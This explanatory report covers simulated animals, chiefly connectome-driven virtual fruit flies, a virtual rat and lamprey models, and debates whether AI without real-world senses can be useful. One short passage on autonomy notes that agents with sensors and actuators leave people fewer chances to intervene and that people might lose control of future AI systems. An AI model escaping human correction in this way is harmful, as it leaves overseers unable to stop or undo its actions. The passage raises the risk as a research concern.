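# Simulated animals without real-world senses: whether they can be useful, and why contact with the world matters for machine intelligence

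## The question and the terms it needs

A simulated animal is a computer model of an animal's body inside a program that computes how bodies push, slide and fall. A model of the animal's nervous system or a trained neural network moves the body. Researchers have built simulated worms, fruit flies, zebrafish, mice and rats, mostly to study how nervous systems control movement. In *The embodied brain*, a review of the field, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) trace the practice back decades to models of walking stick insects and cockroaches. The recent excitement is about flies, because in 2024 neuroscientists published a complete connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Programmers soon began attaching mapped brains to simulated bodies.

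Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the best-known result. A simulated fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself when simulated dust gathers on it, then walks on and eats. The sugar is a quantity in a program, and the fly's taste neurons respond only to that quantity. However long the program runs, it receives no information about the world outside the computer.

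What could anyone use a simulated animal for if it has no real-world senses? The same question arises for AI in general, because there is an old and plausible argument that a system without sensors, means of acting or real feedback can only ever be of limited use.

### Sensing, acting and learning

A household thermostat has most of the parts that the argument mentions. Its thermometer is a sensor, a part that brings information from the world into a system. The switch that turns on the boiler is an actuator, a part through which the system changes the world. The rule that connects them ("below 19 degrees, switch on") is the controller, which people in machine learning usually call a policy. Together they form a feedback loop, in which the boiler warms the room, the thermometer registers the warmth, and the next decision depends on the new reading. If the thermometer is disconnected, the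 boiler can still run on a timer, but it will come on even when the house is already hot.

Animals have the same arrangement with many more parts. A brain receives input only through the sense organs, as The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out, and acts only through muscles and other actuators. Wang-Chen and Ramdya distinguish two nested loops. The inner loop runs between the nervous system and the body, as when receptors in a leg signal the leg's position. The outer loop runs between the body and its surroundings, as when a step forward changes what the eyes see. A simulated animal can have both loops in full, with every stage computed.

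Some demonstrations have less of a feedback loop than they seem to. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed the fly-brain stunts that followed the release of a new connectome and found that most of those with available code did not run the full course from sensation to movement. The fly in the title plays a rhythm game, but its maker had overtrained it on a single track, and it makes little use of what it sees.

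The simulated world comes from a physics simulator, a program that takes the positions, masses and forces at one moment and computes where everything will be a fraction of a second later. When a foot presses on a slope, the simulator calculates whether it grips or slips. MuJoCo, the simulator behind many virtual animals, grew partly out of robotics and simulates joints and contact with the ground well. Fluids remain difficult to simulate, which is a problem for modeling animals that fly or swim.

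People write some controllers by hand and train others. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. A simulated fly might begin by twitching its legs at random, earn points for every millimetre it moves forward, and gradually learn the movements that earn the most. In imitation learning, researchers film a real fly walking, extract the angles of its joints, and train the controller to reproduce them. The two methods overlap, because one way to train an imitator is to reward it for staying close to the recording, and researchers have trained a simulated rat this way. Recordings give the controller information about real flies, whereas a reward rule without recordings gives it only what the rule's author included and what it can learn from the simulator's physics.

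### Degrees of contact with the world

Once started, a sealed simulation receives no data from the real world and moves nothing in it. For example, an invented six-legged creature, with leg lengths that its author made up, might learn by reinforcement to cross invented ground, and everything it learned would be about that ground.

Eon's fly is also sealed while it runs, but very little of it is invented. The shape of its body comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly, its wiring from a real brain, and its gait from controllers trained to imitate real walking. The simulation therefore had a great deal of contact with the world before it ran, through its makers and the biologists who scanned, sliced and filmed real animals. The objection that a simulated fly has never touched reality applies to the running program but not to the data built into it. Even the invented creature's simulation probably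 uses a measured value for gravity.

Wang-Chen and Ramdya reserve the term "digital twin" for a model of one particular animal that is continuously updated with real measurements, ideally in real time. Medicine has a slower version, in which clinicians fit a model of muscles and joints to one patient and refit it as new readings arrive. Others use the term more loosely. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what brain science might contribute to safe AI, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) apply "embodied digital twin" to simulations that learned from recordings of brains and behaviour, with no live link required. Under the stricter definition, those are fitted simulations, however good the fit.

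A twin takes in data but need not move anything, whereas a controller in a robot does both. One group that Wang-Chen and Ramdya review built a physical robot, ZFish, to check what a simulated zebrafish larva had suggested about how the animal responds to moving scenery. In *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a desktop hobby project, a simulated fly nervous system of 166,700 neurons takes in webcam images and drives the legs of a small walking robot. The robot's motion sensors send readings a hundred times a second to the neurons that serve a fly's sense of balance.

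Contact of this kind brings chores that a sealed simulation never has. The model must keep pace with real time: on an ordinary processor this one ran at about a quarter of the speed it needed, and on a graphics card at nearly one and a half times. And its builder had to decide what should happen if the commands stop coming. (After half a second of silence, the motors stop.)

Software agents belong to another branch because they have no body, not even a simulated one. A software agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by using tools. It can run code and read the error messages, look up today's prices or send an email. By the definitions above, the price feed is a sensor and the outgoing email is an actuator. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, picture agents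 that monitor environmental sensors, point a telescope or operate a robotic arm in a laboratory. Such an agent has far more contact with the world than a simulated fly with 87 joints. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. It is therefore different from contact with the world, and whether intelligence needs a body is a separate dispute.

### Three senses of "useful"

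Much of the disagreement about simulated animals comes from mixing up different things that "useful" can mean.

A simulated animal can be a useful research instrument, as a weather model is. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay critical of Eon's publicity, makes this comparison, noting that a weather simulation predicts next week's temperature reasonably accurately and is useful even though it fails further out. In a simulated fly, a researcher can read off every force and the activity of every model neuron, and can cut any connection to see what changes. EPFL, the Swiss university behind the body model that Eon borrowed, describes researchers reading out both what the simulated fly sees and how real neurons might be responding. The simulation itself needs no contact with the world for this, because a researcher can use the results to form a hypothesis and test it on live flies.

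A simulated animal can also be useful as a source of skills for a machine. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed simulated worms, flies and fish as platforms for AI research partly for this reason. A fruit fly navigates with roughly 100,000 neurons, and in their judgement it easily rivalled the best autonomous vehicles of the time while using a tiny fraction of the power. If engineers could extract that ability from a simulated fly, they could try putting it in a drone. The same paper also suggests safety tests on virtual animals, such as testing how prone different architectures are to something like addiction, but that would be using the simulation as an instrument. A skill should be judged by whether it still works when moved into hardware.

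A system can also be useful as a worker that gets things done in the world. A simulated bee isn't useful in this sense, because it doesn't pollinate real flowers. Silver and Sutton have in mind something more like a health assistant that follows a person's sleep and activity through wearable devices for months and adjusts its advice as the readings change.

Eon's fly gets a different verdict under each heading. Eon Systems' own write-up calls it "a research platform and a demonstration platform", a more modest claim than the chief executive's earlier announcement on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In response, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk forward) could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. If so, the behaviour on the screen is no evidence about the wiring, which is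 a serious problem for using the fly to study brains. It is no problem for a robot builder who wants a six-legged walk and would probably prefer the script. Nobody in the dispute thinks the fly does a job.

People also mistake doubts about training agents in simulators for doubts about simulated animals as research tools. Silver and Sutton write that agents trained in simulators mastered closed problems such as board games but "did not leap the gap" to open-ended ones. Whether or not they are right, their criticism concerns simulators as a source of skills and workers, so it gives a physiologist no reason to stop using a simulated rat.

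### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case against systems cut off from the world goes like this:

1. A system without sensors gains no information about the world beyond what was built in.
2. Useful work needs such information, and a way to act on it.
3. Skill gained in a simulator does not carry over to the world by itself.
4. So a system cut off from the world is of limited use.

In the second premise, "useful" has to mean useful as a worker, because otherwise the weather model would be a counterexample. "Such information" has to mean information beyond what was built in. Otherwise a system with enough built-in information could rely on that, and the conclusion would not follow. Without the third premise, one could avoid the conclusion by letting the system learn everything in a sealed simulation and connecting it to the world afterwards.

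Silver and Sutton give the strongest recent version of the argument. They argue that an agent trained only on human thought inherits its errors. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got from each way of thinking to the next by making predictions, running experiments and looking at the results. Grounding is whatever ties a system's internal states to the things they are about. Without it, they say, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Yet one of their examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. AlphaProof had plenty of feedback but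 no physical senses, so a defender of the argument has to decide whether a proof checker counts as contact with the world.

The first premise depends on what "built in" means. The rules of chess have many consequences that no one has yet worked out, and the section on what a system can and cannot learn without sensing or acting covers how far that kind of hidden content extends. Two sections cover the second premise, one on whether intelligence needs a body or only something to check its answers against, and one on what AI without physical senses has achieved. The third premise concerns the reality gap, the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the world behaves. The evidence on it comes from attempts to transfer skills from simulators to real machines. Before all these sections, the report explains how the simulated flies work and then what people use them for, because they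 are the clearest case of the kind of system the conclusion is about.

Contact with the world may make a system more autonomous and harder to control as well as more useful. Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person deciding or approving. Human control is people's ability to predict, correct, stop and undo what it does. (Control engineers use "controllability" to mean a mathematical property of a system and its inputs.) A sealed simulated fly does nothing that anyone would need to undo. A system with live data can run longer without human input, and adding actuators means there is more to reverse when it goes wrong. Silver and Sutton want agents that act independently in the world. Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they acknowledge the safety risk when people have fewer chances to intervene. Mineault and colleagues include purely digital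 agents, along with robots and drones, among the future systems that people might lose control of.

The section on autonomy and human control discusses the corollary. The next section discusses a resulting practical difficulty. A sealed simulation is the safest place to watch a system misbehave, but good behaviour there may predict little about what the system does once it has real sensors and actuators.

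## How the simulated fruit flies of 2026 work

Eon's engineers built their fly mostly from existing parts. The brain model comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The body is NeuroMechFly, a digital fly from EPFL, and MuJoCo computes the physics. A separate model of the fly's visual system serves as its eyes. Eon's only new part was the link between brain and body. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released the brain model's code but not the link's. Philip Shiu, the brain model's first author, is now head of engineering at Eon.

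### The brain model

The simulations start from FlyWire, the 2024 map of one female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. Eon rounds this to 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues worked from an earlier version of the map and simulated the 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished. The map is static, so simulating the brain also requires a rule for what a neuron does with its input.

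Shiu and colleagues used one of the simplest rules available, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each model neuron adds up the input it receives, gradually loses it again, and fires a brief pulse, called a spike, if the total gets high enough. Two equations describe neuron $i$ between spikes:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_{\text{mbr}}} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

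Here $v_i$ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and $V_{\text{rest}}$, which is −52 millivolts, is the voltage it drifts back to when nothing arrives. $T_{\text{mbr}}$ is 20 milliseconds and sets how sluggishly the voltage responds. $g_i$ is the input still acting on the neuron, and it fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds by

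$$w_{j,i} = \pm\, 0.275 \text{ mV} \times (\text{number of synapses from } j \text{ to } i)$$

with a plus sign if neuron $j$ excites its targets and a minus sign if it inhibits them. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires, its voltage returns to −52, and it can't respond to anything for the next 2.2 milliseconds.

One spike arriving through 100 synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to $g_i$, but that input fades before the voltage can respond fully. The voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, peaking about 9 milliseconds later. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so it takes about 160 synapses firing together to make a resting neuron fire, or fewer synapses firing repeatedly.

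Only the wiring and the synapse counts come directly from the map. The sign of each connection depends on the chemical the neuron releases, which a machine-learning program predicted from the microscope images. The electrical constants come from earlier experiments and models. Every neuron gets the same ones because nobody can measure them cell by cell, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Shiu and colleagues tuned only one number themselves, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the extendable mouthpart a fly feeds with.

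Shiu and colleagues tuned the model on the route from sugar to MN9, so a signal getting through is a weak test of it. Other results are better evidence. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. The team also switched on each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding area in the model, and eleven types made MN9 fire. When they used light to switch on the same neurons in living flies, ten of those eleven types made the flies lift the proboscis. Four of the 95 types that had not made MN9 fire in the model also produced a movement in the animal.

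The model also correctly predicted something that nobody had known. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e made food more attractive, since they respond to low levels of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed MN9. When the neurons were switched on in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still drank strong sugar, as in the simulation. In a test of grooming, the model included two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the group with 103 synapses made the grooming neuron fire in the model, and calcium imaging, which shows activity as changes in fluorescence, gave the same result in real flies.

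Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% matched the experimental results. The figure is 84% without the screen of 106 types, where the correct prediction was usually no effect. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. As a result, the model was wrong about a neuron that seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitor. The model also leaves out the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. Some results depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding.

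So there is decent evidence that the wiring of the feeding and antennal grooming circuits carries a lot of information about what they do. All of this evidence predates Eon's fly and needed no simulated body.

### One cycle of 15 milliseconds

Eon Systems runs the brain and the body in turns. Suppose a front leg has just come down on a patch of simulated sugar.

First, the software translates the contact into neural activity, without simulating any chemistry. When it detects that the leg is touching something labelled as sugar, it makes the corresponding taste neurons in the brain model fire at a rate the designers chose.

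Next, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds while the body stays frozen. Spikes spread from the taste neurons to their targets, and then to other neurons. Each connection adds a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, so a signal can cross at most eight synapses in that time, and usually fewer because voltages take several milliseconds to build up. The full response to the sugar may therefore take more than one cycle to emerge.

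The software then reads the activity of a few chosen neurons. Most of them are descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. DNa01 and DNa02 set the turning, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and aDN1 triggers grooming of the antennae. For feeding, the software reads MN9, which drives a muscle directly. If oDN1 becomes quieter and the left and right steering neurons now differ in activity, the software converts this into a short instruction such as "slower, and turn a little".

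Finally, the instruction goes to a walking controller, which calculates how the joints of all six legs should move. MuJoCo computes 15 milliseconds of forces and contacts, and the next step is shorter and at an angle. Whether the leg is now on more sugar or off it determines which taste neurons fire in the next cycle.

Eon's engineers warn that a 15-millisecond cycle may be too slow for some behaviours. Shiu and colleagues' original code, running on a single processor thread, took about five minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, or about 4.5 seconds of computing for each cycle. In a sealed simulation, this slowness only means a longer wait for results.

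### What the designers supplied

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups and recruit one another, but Eon's software reads only a handful. Its engineers also had to decide how strongly each stimulus should excite the sensory neurons and how much activity in DNa02 should turn the body. They write that such mappings can be "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand (as is our case)". They defend the shortcut by comparing it to driving, where someone who knows where the steering wheel and pedals are can predict a good deal about a car without simulating the engine.

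The comparison is partly fair, but in a fly the "engine" is largely made of neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated leg movements, and Eon's fly has none of them. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest influences on motor neurons come mainly from sensory cells in the same part of the body, so a leg's own sensors provide much of its control. Eon's fly replaces these local loops with slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's imitation-trained walking controllers.

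The brain model therefore chooses among movements and adjusts their speed and direction, while the trained controllers produce the movements. A video that the NeuroMechFly group released with its 2024 paper illustrates this division. It shows a simulated fly performing a similar task without a connectome, and its behaviour looks remarkably like that of Eon's fly.

The visual system does even less. Its model predicts how the fly's visual neurons would respond to the simulated scene, and Eon's software passes those responses to the matching neurons in the brain model. Eon's engineers call the resulting activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it doesn't substantially affect what the fly does. An approaching shadow does excite escape neurons in the brain model, but the team hasn't yet given the body an escape movement. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*,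 the neurons that light up beside the walking fly in the video come from this visual model. Most of the activity viewers saw therefore had little effect on the fly's behavior.

Learning and internal state are also largely missing. A real fly reacts to sugar differently depending on whether it is hungry, has recently mated or has learned to associate a smell with danger. In Eon's fly, the connections between neurons don't change, and the simulation has no measure of hunger. This limits the fly more than the lack of real sugar does. Although it has a working feedback loop, it would be no better at finding banana after a thousand hours of searching than it was in the first minute.

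### The claim of an upload

Eon announced the fly on 7 March 2026 as the first "multi-behaviour" brain upload. The next day its chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and the technical account followed on 10 March. Most people take "upload" to mean a copy of a particular animal's mind that runs on a computer and behaves as the animal would have.

Fly researchers quickly objected, as The Verge reported in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School, who helped map the brain and nerve cord, said that Eon had under-delivered and should have tested the fly's behaviour against real data using clearly defined measures. He added that the fly does not fly. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine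 learning at Carnegie Mellon, said the group was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections.

Nayebi's objection needs some qualification. The model does include neurotransmitters, though only as a predicted sign (excitatory or inhibitory), and it uses synapse counts to approximate connection strength. These approximations worked well in the feeding and grooming circuits, but how well they would work in the rest of the brain is unknown.

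Andregg had also claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but Bates noted that the technical account never explained the figure. Shiu and colleagues' paper reports the same percentage of correct predictions for a brain model without a body. Most of those predictions were about which neurons respond to a taste or move the proboscis. If Andregg's figure comes from there, it doesn't measure how accurately the simulated fly behaves.

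The most serious criticism is that the video may prove little about the brain model. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia research campus, said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington had just used a worm's connectome to make a simulated fly's body walk. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation and so has reason to want an upload to succeed, similarly argues that a controller with a built-in gait will turn even a noisy or badly timed command into a respectable step, which hides the brain model's mistakes.

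This criticism is right about walking but somewhat weaker for feeding and grooming. The routes from dust on the antennae to aDN1 and from sugar to MN9 run through real wiring, and Shiu and colleagues had tested both against living flies. The connectome quite plausibly determines when the simulated fly grooms and eats, but the video can't show this, because the timing is simple enough for a short script to reproduce.

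Eon's own people don't all defend the word "upload". Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". "Digital twin" doesn't fit the strict definition either, since the fly combines measurements from several animals. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* recounts that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, complained publicly that it had ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg stood by the claim, telling The Verge that uploading comes in levels and that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". The technical account doesn't address consciousness. Even saying that the fly can "see" is generous, since so few senses affect its behaviour.

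### Janelia's flies

Researchers at Janelia, a campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, have been working more slowly towards a simulated fly and have tried to include the parts that Eon's leaves out.

Work on these simulations began with the body. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a physics simulation of a whole fly body in *Nature*. The simulation, known as flybody, can walk and fly. Its controllers, trained with reinforcement learning, follow simple high-level steering commands, much as the controllers in Eon's fly do. Eon chose not to use flybody. Flybody has no connectome and uses trained artificial networks in place of a nervous system. It showed that a simulated fly body could move realistically, but not how a fly's own neurons would produce that movement.

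The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so it can't show on its own how the brain moves the legs. Shiu and colleagues chose to study feeding partly because the motor neurons for the proboscis lie inside the mapped region, whereas the descending neurons that control the legs extend beyond it. Eon's software reads its steering commands where the map ends, and everything beyond that point had to come from another source.

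In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, which maps the nerve cord as well as the brain of one male fly. The map contains about 166,700 neurons and, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, 125 million synaptic connections. Software did much of the tracing, but people still had to check it. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years.

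With the cord included, a researcher can trace a complete route from a sense organ through the brain to the neurons that move a leg. Berg and colleagues also used the map to compare the sexes, and found 8,069 types of neuron that look the same in males and females, 138 that differ, 289 that only males have and 71 that only females have. The differences are concentrated in the higher centres of the brain, while the sensory and motor parts of the nervous system are largely alike. The sex of the mapped fly therefore probably matters less for connecting its nervous system to a simulated leg than for simulating courtship.

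At the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington in November 2026, the Janelia researcher Mason McGill presented a model that joins a connectome to a body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes the model. The team reconstructed a fly's body and its movements from high-resolution images. It then linked each of the 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to the sensory neurons that carry their signals. A command in this model has to travel through the nerve cord's wiring to individual muscles, whereas Eon's fly uses a walking controller.

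The method extends earlier work on vision, which also produced the visual model in Eon's fly. In 2024 McGill and others, together with a group in Tübingen, took the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained a network with that wiring to detect moving objects in video. The wiring map fixed which neurons connect, and training filled in what the map leaves out. The activity of the model's neurons matched recordings from real flies responding to motion. This approach is less simple than the model by Shiu and colleagues, which had one tuned number. They mention a trained model with 734 tuned numbers.

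The team reported that when they prompted the new model's digital fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons that help adjust gait became active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies making the same movement. When they artificially activated those neurons while the digital fly was walking straight ahead, it turned.

The second half of that result would mean nothing in Eon's fly, because its designers wrote the rule that DNa01 and DNa02 turn the body. In Janelia's model, the turn has to emerge from the cord, the muscles and whatever training adds. The first half is the kind of evidence Carboncopies had asked for, because it compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. The training still leaves doubt about how much the real wiring matters, since a network with enough adjustable numbers can learn to steer in many ways. Benjamin Cowley of Cold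 Spring Harbor Laboratory proposed checking models of this type by repeating the training with randomly connected neurons and seeing whether the same behaviour appears. If a randomly wired model steered equally well and showed the same activity in its descending neurons, the real wiring would account for little of the result.

Outsiders can't yet run that check. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist at Oregon Health & Science University, helped build the connectome behind the model. As of late November, she was still waiting for Janelia's team to release the model so she could try it. She called the approach very promising. Her opinion carries some weight because the steering neurons in Eon's fly come from a study she led.

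### Flies in video games

The male connectome was free to download, and within days programmers had it "playing" games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* covered its use in Doom and Super Mario 64. Other programmers used it in Minecraft, the rhythm game Beat Saber and cryptocurrency trading.

Nothing in a fly's brain connects the picture of a monster to the button that fires a shotgun. The programmer has to decide which neurons the picture should excite and which should count as pressing the button, then find a way to make the activity in between useful. Mineault describes two common ways to do this, and writes that in both "it's cool but the connectome is beside the point". One is to train a very flexible controller on top of the connectome. The fly's neurons respond to the screen in some way, and the controller learns which combinations of responses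 should press which button. The skill is then in the controller, and the connectome mainly scrambles the picture on its way there. The other is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works backwards from each error and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce it. After enough adjustment, the network may still have the fly's wiring diagram, but training on the game has determined the connection strengths.

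Other demonstrations, like the overtrained Beat Saber fly, lack part of the loop. Two of the earlier game projects, DOOMFLY and Fly64, do not send the results of movement back to the brain, according to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, whose webcam-driven walking robot is partly based on both.

Mineault was happy to see the public playing with real scientific data, and he attributes the difficulty to the data rather than to lazy programming. A connectome leaves out how much current each synapse passes, how long that takes and how excitable the receiving neuron is. Uniform guesses for these values worked well enough for Shiu and colleagues in circuits where a few steps lead from a taste to a movement. Mineault considers getting the whole path from sensation to movement to work in an intact connectome still a research problem, but he thinks the newly mapped nerve cord could change a great deal because it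 gives a simulated brain its own route to a simulated body.

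## What simulated animals are used for, and what lifelike movement does not prove

Most researchers who build simulated animals want to learn something about the real animal that is hard to measure directly, not to create an upload or a video game. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe two ways to do this. A researcher can start from a recording of a real animal and work backwards to the forces and signals behind the movement, or start from a hypothesis about the nervous system and simulate it to see whether it produces the right behaviour.

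### Working backwards from a recording

A camera shows where a rat's leg is, but not how hard the muscles are pulling. Electrodes can measure muscle activity, but a rat with electrodes in every muscle would no longer move naturally. A simulated body offers a way to estimate the muscle forces without electrodes.

Software first turns the film into joint angles. The next step, inverse dynamics, is to find the forces that would produce those angles. For a single limb segment that swings freely from one joint, it amounts to

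$$\tau = I\ddot{q} + m g l \sin q$$

Here $q$ is the segment's angle from hanging straight down, $\ddot{q}$ its angular acceleration, $m$ its mass, $l$ the distance from the joint to its centre of mass, $I$ its moment of inertia about the joint, and $g$ gravity. Researchers get $q$ and $\ddot{q}$ from the film and the rest from the body model, then calculate the torque $\tau$ at the joint. In a whole animal, dozens of joints pull on one another and the feet push against the ground, so researchers use the simulator to do the calculations.

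Working out muscle activity from joint torques is harder, because animals have more muscles than they need. Many patterns of muscle activity would bend a knee in the same way. A common fix is to assume that the animal uses the least total activation that produces the torques. That's a reasonable guess, but it tends to miss cases where an animal tenses opposing muscles to stiffen a joint, as people do when they walk on ice.

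Researchers can use the same replay to estimate what the animal felt. In one study that Wang-Chen and Ramdya review, researchers replayed primates' reaching movements in a model of bones and muscles. They worked out how the muscle spindles, the receptors that sense stretch, would have responded, then used those responses to test ideas about what information the spindles send to the brain. Other researchers have used simulated contact forces to measure how vigorously a fly grooms itself.

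None of this needs a simulated brain, because the recording moves the body, so the dispute over whether Eon's fly is an upload doesn't affect it. But the simulated body must be accurate. If the model's limb is 20% too heavy throughout, every torque in the equation above is 20% too large, yet the animation looks exactly the same. Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn that simulations produce plausible results so easily that they can create false confidence. They also want modellers to separate settings needed only to run the simulation, such as the length of a time step, from physical properties of the animal, such as the stiffness of a joint. A modeller can adjust the time step freely, but shouldn't change the stiffness just to make the simulation run better.

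### Running a hypothesis forwards

Biologists have long argued about how much of the rhythm in an animal's movement comes from central pattern generators, circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input, and how much comes from each part of the body reacting to its own sensors. With a simulated body, they can build each kind of controller and see how the body moves.

Sometimes the body's own mechanics help produce movement. When researchers put a model of a jellyfish's nerves and muscles into simulated water, they found that muscle activation spreads across the bell at the same speed as the bell's elastic deformation. The two reinforce each other, and the jellyfish swims efficiently. A model of the nerves alone couldn't have shown this. Simulated bodies also have medical uses. One group simulated a reflex-controlled human leg to look for kinds of nerve or muscle damage that could make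 it walk on its toes or heels, as some patients do after a stroke or spinal injury.

A success of this kind shows that a mechanism could produce the behaviour, though the animal may produce it another way. A failure can be more informative if the body model is good enough that we can rule it out as the cause.

Researchers can also damage a simulated animal in ways that would be difficult or objectionable in a live one. Wang-Chen and Ramdya cite a study of swimming in lampreys, which are jawless, eel-shaped fish. The researchers in that study built a lamprey-like model and a physical robot, gave them several hypothetical controllers, and tested how well each controller coped with disturbances, including a cut spinal cord. With decentralized control, in which parts of the body respond to forces sensed locally, the model kept swimming after the injury. In *Multisensory feedback makes swimming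 circuits robust against spinal transection*, Yasui, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report similar robustness in a model of elongated fish that uses both pressure and stretch feedback. The same feedback also lets the model crawl on land.

Biologists can cut a lamprey's spinal cord, and the procedure is not rare. They like lampreys for this research because, as the review *Animal Models of Spinal Cord Injury* explains, the animals' nerve fibres grow back and they swim again within weeks. For the experiments in *Changes in functional properties and 5-HT modulation*, researchers working under a licence and British animal-protection law anaesthetized young adult lampreys, cut the cord about a centimetre below the last gill, and kept the animals for eight to ten weeks.

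The simulation spares animals and makes the comparison cleaner. A researcher can cut the spinal cord of the same simulated lamprey at twenty different places, repairing it after each test, then repeat the series with another controller. In a living lamprey that has recovered, regrown fibres may be carrying commands across the cut, but the simulated cord stays cut during each test, so any coordinated swimming behind the injury must come from local control and the mechanics of the body.

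In living animals, experimenters can switch on a small number of chosen neurons with light, or dose a whole brain region with a drug, but they mostly can't impose a chosen pattern of activity on a large network, which takes only a few lines of code in a simulation.

### The virtual rodent

Researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind have spent several years working on a simulated rat. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built its body in MuJoCo from measurements of laboratory rats and introduced it in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019). The body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom (independent ways it can bend or turn). A camera on its head provides a 64-by-64-pixel image, and other simulated sensors measure joint angles, paw contact and which way is up. Other researchers have since used the same body. For example, *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*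 uses it to test a theory of how rats find their way, and describes the skeleton as having 67 bones, modelled on the average of seven rats.

In 2019 the team trained a single neural network to do four things with this body: run along a corridor and jump the gaps in it, collect blue orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice with a forepaw. The taps had to be 800 milliseconds apart, give or take 100. The network received no label for the current task, so it had to identify the task from the camera images. The training used rewards and no recordings of real rats. The bowl was so much harder than the other tasks that the team first trained a specialist network on it, then used that network to help train the general one.

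The researchers then studied the network as a neuroscientist would study a brain, by recording from its units while the virtual rodent ran about. Activity in the network's core, which combined sight with the senses of the body, rose and fell over one to ten seconds, while activity in the layers that issued movement commands changed within a fraction of a second. Even those layers didn't strongly represent forces. The virtual rodent galloped at a rat's stride frequency, but its movements weren't quite those of a rat.

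Studying a simulated animal's network is a good exercise in the methods of neuroscience, because every connection can be inspected, but by itself it gives no information about a rat's brain. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) recorded the whole-body movements of rats in an open arena, along with the activity of neurons in two regions involved in movement, the motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum. They then trained a network to make a virtual body reproduce those movements, and compared the network's activity during each movement with the activity of the rat's neurons during the same movement.

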